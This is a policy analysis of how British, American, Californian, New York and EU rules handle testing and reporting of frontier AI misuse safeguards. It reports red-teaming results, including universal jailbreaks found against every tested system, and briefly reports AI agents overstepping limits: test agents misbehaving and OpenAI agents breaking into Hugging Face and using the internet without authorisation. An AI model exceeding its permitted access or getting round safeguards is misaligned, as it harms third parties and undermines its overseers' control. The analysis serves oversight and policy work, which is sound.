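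The Home Office can also pursue criminal legislation, which a testing institute can't. The new team's subjects include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Developers can block requests for these without inconveniencing honest users, but their filters don't cover private tools made for the purpose. That same month, the government had announced it would make owning such tools illegal.

The press release also promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and a Ministry of Defence laboratory. One visible result is the advice on jailbreak disclosure that the UK AI Security Institute and the NCSC published in September 2025. The NCSC also helped the institute tighten its security after the institute's agents misbehaved in July 2026. The institute resumed most of its tests around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating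 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In July 2026 the government broke up the technology department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. According to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and getting the civil service to use AI. The people who test safeguards now work in the same department as people whose job is to promote AI. This could affect the testers' independence more than the new name did, although there is no public sign yet that it has.

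### Safeguard tests under both names

The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team wrote its main guidance before the institute was renamed. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduces a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards. The team argued that machine learning tends to advance faster once researchers have a clear problem statement and a good test, and that the same should hold for safeguards. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues followed under the new name, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as a continuation of the principles.

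The team defined a misuse safeguard in almost the same words under both names, as a technical measure that stops users from "eliciting harmful information or actions" from a model. This definition covers all users, whatever their intent, so it avoids the difficulty that filters pose for Lin and colleagues' definitions.

The UK AI Security Institute also still uses the word "safety". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 described the institute as "dedicated to AI safety and security research". In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing, under a headline about strengthening "frontier AI safety".

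### From ten minutes to seven hours

The Trends Report draws on two years of tests, many of them from before the renaming. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. Anthropic had found that two known attacks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at a science test. Given UK AISI's results, a skilled attacker can apparently avoid most of that loss.

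The best-known result compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from one pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it is less general than that phrase suggests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says his team might need 30 minutes for one developer's latest model and five hours for another's. Since the time needed can differ tenfold between models of about the same age, a different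 pair could easily have shown a much smaller improvement or none.

Outside biology, the UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. It attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. To check whether more capable models are also more robust, it compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. It found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097), with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

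Like FAR.AI's prices, these times measure the strength of a safeguard but not uplift.

Results from 2026 show a similarly wide gap for hacking. According to Anthropic, UK AISI needed days to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 for long automated work, while the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop the model from attempting exploits.

### The American institute and its guidance on misuse

The American institute's early work also fits its old name poorly, because it began with misuse by malicious actors, which many engineers treat as a matter of security. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft known as NIST AI 800-1. MIRI, a research nonprofit concerned with AI that might surpass human abilities, responded with *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*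 (2024), which acknowledges the draft's focus on malicious actors and asks for later guidance on accidents and misaligned models.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, wanted the draft to call for more rigorous testing. CDT (2024) asked that red teams include experts on the relevant harm, learn the common ways around safeguards, and test the model in realistic conditions. It also wanted developers to explain how uncertain their results become once another company builds a product on the model. For example, a bank building a chatbot might change the model's instructions or leave out a filter, and the developer's measured refusal rate would then be a poor guide to how often the chatbot refuses.

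The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, and in May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that advises it. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups for the new version, including one on chemical and biological security, so its work still covers weapons. According to the article, NIST never shared records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments under the old name.

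CAISI kept testing models, and in May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports. The administration had previously preferred to leave developers alone, and the article presents Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos as a major reason for the change. CAISI later tested Fable 5's safeguards during the export-control dispute.

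### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* divides the work as follows:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| **NSA** | Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" |
| **Treasury, NSA and CISA, the cybersecurity agency** | Lead the design of a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers |
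| **CISA** | Also issues directives on defending civilian federal systems and helps hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for defence |
| **Treasury** | Also sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |
| **Commerce, through NIST** | Advises the three lead agencies |

The order does not mention CAISI or use the words "safety" or "safeguard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

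The classified test measures how good a model is at hacking, not how hard it is to misuse. Two equally capable models would get the same designation even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none. Measuring capability first is reasonable, since nobody can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough without knowing what the model could do without it. But the order does not require anyone to test the safeguards afterward.

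Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That would probably be enough time to test its safeguards, since UK AISI has broken even strong systems within hours or days. At the end of the Fable dispute, Anthropic went further than the order by promising agencies early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

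The order creates no power to stop a release and explicitly bars its use as the basis for a licensing scheme. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some attackers, but it gives developers no new duty to prevent misuse.

### What became of the voluntary framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that they had finished and that the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way to test hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document,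 the measurements or the starting date.

The framework was still secret on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for testing and found the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell what standard Astra had to meet or whether anybody attacked its safeguards.

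CAISI meanwhile was renamed again. An executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA rushed to comply. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center had just issued advice with the NSA and CISA on AI agents that act without instructions, based partly on its own tests of models and their safeguards. This renaming doesn't seem to have interrupted its work either.

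### What each home brings

| | UK AISI | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat information** | Partnerships with the NCSC, defence scientists and the Home Office | Joint work with the NSA and CISA | Its own intelligence |
| **Hold over developers** | Cooperation by agreement | Cooperation by agreement, though its parent department controls exports | Decides which models are "covered", within a voluntary scheme |
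| **What the public sees** | Regular results, often without model names | Guidance and some results | No results from the classified test |
| **Subjects** | Weapons, hacking, crime, loss of control, effects on society | Frontier capabilities, including chemical and biological security | Hacking, under the June order |

Classified information could improve the weakest numbers in a safety case, the estimates of how many people attempt an attack and how long they persist. An intelligence agency may know much more about this than the experts a developer would survey, at least for hacking groups. But neither the public nor a developer whose staff lack clearance could check a risk estimate built on secret figures.

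The Fable dispute shows that an agency's legal powers can matter more than its expertise. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tests safeguards but cannot withdraw a model, while the department's export-control bureau can restrict one. Developers may feel less free to refuse CAISI's voluntary tests when another part of the same department has already forced a competitor offline.

### Narrower and more secret?

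There is little evidence that UK AISI has neglected other harms since it took on a security remit, although some critics think such a remit has that effect. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the change as a move from preventing harm to defending against it. UK AISI's later Trends Report covers models that might evade human control, and it reports that over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Hogarth and Kyle can fairly cite this as evidence that work on other harms continued.

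The criticism applies better to the June order because its tests cover only hacking. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The order's classified test wouldn't measure whether a model could help with such work. CAISI can still examine biological safeguards under its own agreements with developers, but the order gives it no new role in this.

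The other complaint is about secrecy. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs out of faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also covers the decision to withhold the framework and the responses to it.

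UK AISI says it withholds the details of its most dangerous tests because publishing them could help people misuse models. That is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak or a set of weapons questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the standard a model must meet or the fact that a company took part. The White House has not offered a fuller defence and did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment.

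Secrecy also makes a common test harder to develop. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research centre GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. One principle behind its recommendations is that companies' results should be comparable. A government tester is well placed to help because it can attack several developers' models with the same experts and the same questions. It could then publish each model's name and how long its safeguards lasted without revealing the jailbreak. UK AISI published the times in its Trends Report but not the names, so the developer whose safeguards lasted ten minutes faced no public pressure to improve them.

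## "Safety and security" in frontier AI laws and the EU code of practice

Government testers in Britain and the United States mostly rely on developers' cooperation, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made parts of the work compulsory. California and New York first used the term "safety and security protocol", then replaced it with "frontier AI framework", the usual name for documents that companies already publish. The EU kept both "safety" and "security" and gave each its own set of duties.

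### The bill California's governor vetoed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol". The bill defines this as documented technical and organisational rules for managing the model's risks throughout its life, which anyone who trains, runs or gives access to the model has to follow. The definition doesn't separate safety from security.

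Two of the bill's other duties cover misuse. One requires reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe changes to the model, even by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hackers. The other requires reasonable care to add safeguards that keep the model from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents could count toward either duty, but only the cybersecurity duty specifies how capable an attacker the developer must plan for.

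The bill also required developers to state their protocols' requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had followed them. That would have ruled out many of the "may consider" phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks. Developers' tests had to cover what could happen after someone modified the model, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards against misuse. OpenAI ran a test of this kind voluntarily a year later, before it released gpt-oss.

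A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had separate seats for an expert in AI safety, one in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and one in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The drafters evidently saw these as different kinds of expertise, even though they combined safety and security in the protocol's name.

SB 1047 would also have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability for breaking the law onto its customers. OpenAI's current terms for organisations with special cyber access make the customer cover some of OpenAI's losses if a thief misuses the customer's account. Under the bill, that term might not have protected OpenAI if its own violation had contributed to the harm.

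### New York's act as the legislature passed it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, adopted the phrase and defines a safety and security protocol in five parts. The first describes reasonable protections against critical harm. The second describes cybersecurity protections that reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models", including by "sophisticated actors". The other three cover testing, compliance with the act and naming a senior person to be responsible.

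RAISE therefore put misuse beside unauthorised access, as SB 1047 had, but it is less certain what this would have meant for jailbreaks. Courts often interpret a word in light of the words around it, which here concern cybersecurity. On a narrow reading, the clause covers an intruder who breaks into the developer's systems and misuses the model there, but not a paying customer who uses a jailbreak. A broad reading, which covers both, seems more natural because the clause presents misuse as an alternative to unauthorised access and the act separately requires tests of whether the model "could be misused".

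The choice of reading would have had a limited effect, because a developer also had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before release, and that duty clearly covered jailbreaks. But only the cybersecurity clause referred to sophisticated actors. On the narrow reading, a developer could have argued that its filters had to be appropriate but, unlike its defences against intruders, did not have to withstand such actors.

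The act also dealt with the causal question that Qi and colleagues found unclear in American liability law, whether a user's crime breaks the link between the developer and the harm. Under RAISE, a harm that another person inflicts counts as the developer's only if all of the following are true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about.
- The other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities.
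- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols".

A misuse safeguard fits any of the three descriptions in the last condition, so nobody would have had to classify it. This rule determined only what counted as a critical harm under the act, which gave injured people no right to sue.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), this was a week after President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws. Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

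### Why California settled on "frontier AI framework"

California had by then enacted SB 53, whose early versions also required a safety and security protocol. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes how the sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They recast protocols as frontier AI frameworks, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

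The analysis doesn't explain why a "framework" would worry opponents less than a "protocol", but the law's findings suggest a reason. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, describes frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers have already established voluntarily. The legislature named the compulsory document after the voluntary one, so a company could start from what it had already published.

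The new name probably changed little by itself, since SB 53 still defines a framework as a set of protocols: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The amendments on audits and incidents mattered much more.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Misuse safeguards fall under the third, mitigations for catastrophic risks, though the list doesn't name misuse. The seventh is cybersecurity, which here means practices that prevent insiders or outsiders from altering or taking unreleased model weights. The law thus separates protections against misuse from protections against theft, much as Anthropic's ASL-3 standards do. It doesn't specify how capable an attacker either kind of protection should withstand.

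Companies have to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a legal reason to promise less. A developer that promises to fix every universal jailbreak within a week may break the law if it takes a month, while a promise only to "consider" a fix would be almost impossible to enforce. As a partial remedy, developers must publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and justify it. They must also describe how they use outsiders to check whether their mitigations work, although the law doesn't require them to hire any.

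### New York follows California

Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 provisions and replaces "safety and security protocol" with California's term and definition before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also removes both the reference to misuse in the cybersecurity clause and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

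The two states' laws still differ in places. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. That may give New York a somewhat better case against a vague framework. New York also dropped "security" from the document's name, but it gave supervision to a regulator that knows security well. Supervision moved from the state's homeland security division to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that this department already oversees cybersecurity and has experience with reports of cyber incidents.

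Cooley also writes that the 2025 act required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The version of the bill that the amendment repeals contains neither provision. Of the four state texts, only SB 1047 had an audit requirement:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed in 2025 | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | Safety and security protocol, for risks throughout a model's life | Safety and security protocol, in five parts | Frontier AI framework, for catastrophic risks | The same as SB 53, but "in detail" |
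| **Where misuse belongs** | Cybersecurity clause and general safeguards | Cybersecurity clause, testing and general safeguards | Mitigations | Mitigations |
| **When theft of weights is reportable** | If it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | If it gives evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | If it results in death or injury | If it results in death or injury |
| **Who receives reports** | Attorney General | Attorney General and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
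| **Normal deadline** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| **Who can sue** | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Both enacted laws also set a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The row on theft shows the largest difference in substance. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the last amendments added this condition. A spy who copies a model usually injures nobody at the time. If someone later injures people with a weapon built using the stolen copy, the theft becomes reportable then, provided someone can trace the weapon back to it.

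That is a reasonable way to record accidents but a poor way to handle a security breach. A prompt report of stolen weights would give the authorities time to prepare before any harm occurred.

### Which harms the laws cover

The definitions of catastrophe also determine which safeguards a framework must describe, and they treat weapons and hacking differently. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualifies, but a cyberattack does so only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

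That wording excludes a criminal who gets an exploit from a jailbroken model and then runs the attack himself, however much damage he does. SB 1047 would have covered him if he had attacked critical infrastructure and the model had given him precise instructions. The Claude espionage campaign of 2025 is a borderline case because lawyers could argue about whether the operators' brief approvals were meaningful oversight. Developers' hacking safeguards, which caused the dispute over Fable 5, are therefore only partly required by law in California, as they will be in New York.

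The laws also exclude harm from information that people can find elsewhere, which is a legal version of uplift. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the information must be publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", their term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The exclusion therefore covers information in a textbook but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot or a model anyone can download.

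This prevents developers from excusing their own models by pointing to each other's, which the jailbreak severity scales allow. However, the law may require precautions that no longer protect anyone once a capable open-weight model gives the same help. Counting other models makes sense for a severity score that ranks repairs, but leaving them out seems better for a legal duty, because otherwise the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

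### Two kinds of mitigation in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Its longest chapter, Safety and Security, covers safety mitigations and security mitigations in separate commitments, the fifth and the sixth.

Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and releasing a model in stages. The code requires them to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or hostile retraining. Security mitigations protect the model weights and the computers that hold them from theft and unauthorised access. A developer has to specify which attackers these security mitigations should stop.

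The code therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of safety, and protection of the weights as part of security. The important difference from SB 53 is that the code's safety commitment also requires developers to account for adversaries. A developer can't meet it just by showing that the model refuses plainly worded harmful requests.

The code's list of risks is also wider. A developer must always assess four: hacking, weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The hacking and weapons risks include making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started. This covers the criminal whom California's definition excludes because he runs the attack himself.

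The security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The safety commitment has no such exemption. If the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI found for open-weight models in hacking also held for general capability, a developer's best model could drop out of the security commitment within a year, but the developer would still have to guard it against jailbreaks. This difference makes more sense if a provider remains responsible for what its own product does than if both commitments aim to keep a capability away from attackers.

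### What a compliant document looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might put the code into practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, published one version in August and another in November. The November version also takes account of SB 53 and marks which passages come from the code and which from SB 53. The sample isn't an official template, and METR doesn't think it is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

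For each risk, the sample defines a tier of dangerous capability and lists what the developer must do before a model reaches it:

| | Hacking | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier** | Solves, half of the time, problems that take a median expert eight hours | Significantly raises a non-expert's chance of causing more than 100 deaths |
| **Before developing the model** | Protection of the weights against most malicious attackers | The same |
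| **Before releasing it** | Identity checks, monitoring and bans, "best-effort" refusals and filters | Identity checks, monitoring and bans, refusals and filters that work "robustly" |
| **Test for jailbreaks** | None specified | Thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak |

Timing explains much of the practical difference between the two kinds of mitigation. Somebody can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place before development. Customers can misuse the model only once they have access to it, so misuse safeguards aren't needed until release.

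The measures also differ in whether they specify an attacker. METR ties security to a published scale from the research institute RAND, on which each level corresponds to a class of attacker. For jailbreaks, the sample gives a number of hours but doesn't specify an attacker. An expert can do much more in an hour than a novice, so two developers could both report thousands of hours and have tested very different things. The condition is also hard to meet if read strictly, because UK AISI's experts have quickly broken even well-defended systems.

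The hacking tier shows how quickly such documents become outdated. In 2025, METR's sample asked for "best-effort" filters against hacking and reserved the strict requirements for weapons. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models because of the models' hacking abilities. The code partly accounts for this by requiring a framework to be state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that copied the 2025 sample today would therefore probably fall short. The tiers are METR's suggestion, since the code leaves developers to write their own.

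The sample also includes a schedule of tests. The developer runs light tests during training, for instance each time the effective computing power doubles. It makes a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and repeats this at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. External evaluators get access to versions with minimal safety mitigations, so they can measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

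### Who signed, and who can enforce it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

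California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, according to Cooley, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The full duties in both states apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single California fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and the state laws depend more on publicity than on fines. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

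The two state laws may not last, either. Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but both remain valid until Congress or a court acts.

### A universal jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone

Suppose that three weeks after a model's release, a researcher privately sends its developer a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. The developer confirms that it works. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it to cause harm. The table shows whom the developer would have to tell, and compares this with a theft of the model's weights that has also caused no injury so far:

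| | Universal jailbreak, no harm yet | Stolen weights, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Probably the Attorney General, within 72 hours | Attorney General, within 72 hours, if the risk of critical harm has demonstrably risen |
| **RAISE as passed** | Probably the Attorney General and the homeland security division, within 72 hours | The same two bodies, within 72 hours, on a similar condition |
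| **SB 53** | Nobody | Nobody |
| **RAISE as amended** | Nobody, unless the new office adds a rule | Nobody, unless the new office adds a rule |
| **EU code** | AI Office, through an updated model report, if the jailbreak undermines the risk assessment | AI Office, within five days |

Under the two abandoned texts, the jailbreak would probably have been a "critical failure" of technical controls. Each text also required the event to show an increased risk of critical harm, which a developer could dispute if the answers were inaccurate or easy to find elsewhere. The 72-hour period began when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. A company that ignored the researcher's email might have argued that the period had not started because it did not yet know about the jailbreak.

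SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A user jailbreaking a model doesn't fit this fourth kind. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't cover a jailbreak that has caused no harm either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

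California could still learn of the jailbreak if an employee reported it to the Attorney General. SB 53 protects employees who deal with such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. New York's amended act has no equivalent protection. A developer that publicly claimed its model had no known universal jailbreak might be making a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. But a developer that makes no public claim about the jailbreak and follows its framework can lawfully keep the jailbreak secret.

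The European route is less direct. If the jailbreak causes no harm, it isn't a serious incident under the AI Act. In METR's sample, however, the developer repeats its full assessment and updates its report to the AI Office whenever the assumptions behind its decision to accept a risk change materially. A universal jailbreak would very likely change those assumptions materially if the developer had accepted the risk because its filters were strong. Much depends on the developer's judgment, since it could call the jailbreak minor, fix it in two days and conclude that nothing material had changed. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. That promise is more direct than any of these rules, but it binds only one company.

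None of the state texts requires the developer to warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to fill this gap. New York's new office could come closest to filling it by regulation, because the amended act lets it consider further reporting requirements and pass incident reports to other government bodies.

The narrow definition has some advantages. If skilled testers keep finding universal jailbreaks in most models, requiring developers to report each one within 72 hours could overwhelm a small state office. Many of the reports would cover jailbreaks that the developer had already fixed. Each report would also tell more people about a working attack, although both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. A severity threshold would solve most of these problems, but neither state had an agreed severity scale to refer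 to when it wrote its law, and the scales of 2026 still leave out biological and chemical weapons.

The same narrowness affects incidents without a malicious user. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were doing things no user had requested, which both abandoned texts list as a kind of incident. Under those texts, OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours of concluding on 20 July that its agents were responsible. It might have had to report weeks sooner, because an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet use by the end of May. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The clause on deception might apply, but lawyers would first have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether the test they were taking was designed to bring out that behaviour.

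### What the joint phrase achieves

The best reason to write "safety and security" into a law is to avoid the kind of gap found in Europe's rules on chemical plants. The older state texts closed that gap by listing stolen weights, failed controls and unintended model behaviour together as incidents, so a developer didn't have to know whether anyone had meant harm before reporting one.

The definitions did more than the phrase "safety and security" to close the gap between the two. SB 53 doesn't use the phrase, but its findings cover both "malicious uses and malfunctions". SB 1047 used the phrase for a document without defining which part was safety and which was security. If the legislature had passed only that definition, a developer could have written a protocol full of accident statistics, added one page on passwords, and claimed to have dealt with both.

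This vagueness affects misuse safeguards most. Lawmakers tend to name an attacker when they write about security, as SB 1047 did with advanced persistent threats, but use words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" for safety. Filters and refusals are treated as safety measures, so they are held to a standard written for accidents. RAISE would have avoided this only if a court read "misuse" broadly, and the laws that replaced these two texts don't mention the attacker's skill.

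The EU code handles the distinction between safety and security better by keeping a separate commitment for each and requiring both to withstand an adversary. It could also require developers to name the attackers their misuse safeguards should stop, as they already must for theft. Anthropic did this voluntarily for ASL-3 when it limited the deployment standard to attackers with basic technical training. A regulator could then assess whether a developer had planned for the right attackers and whether its red team was at least as skilled as they were.
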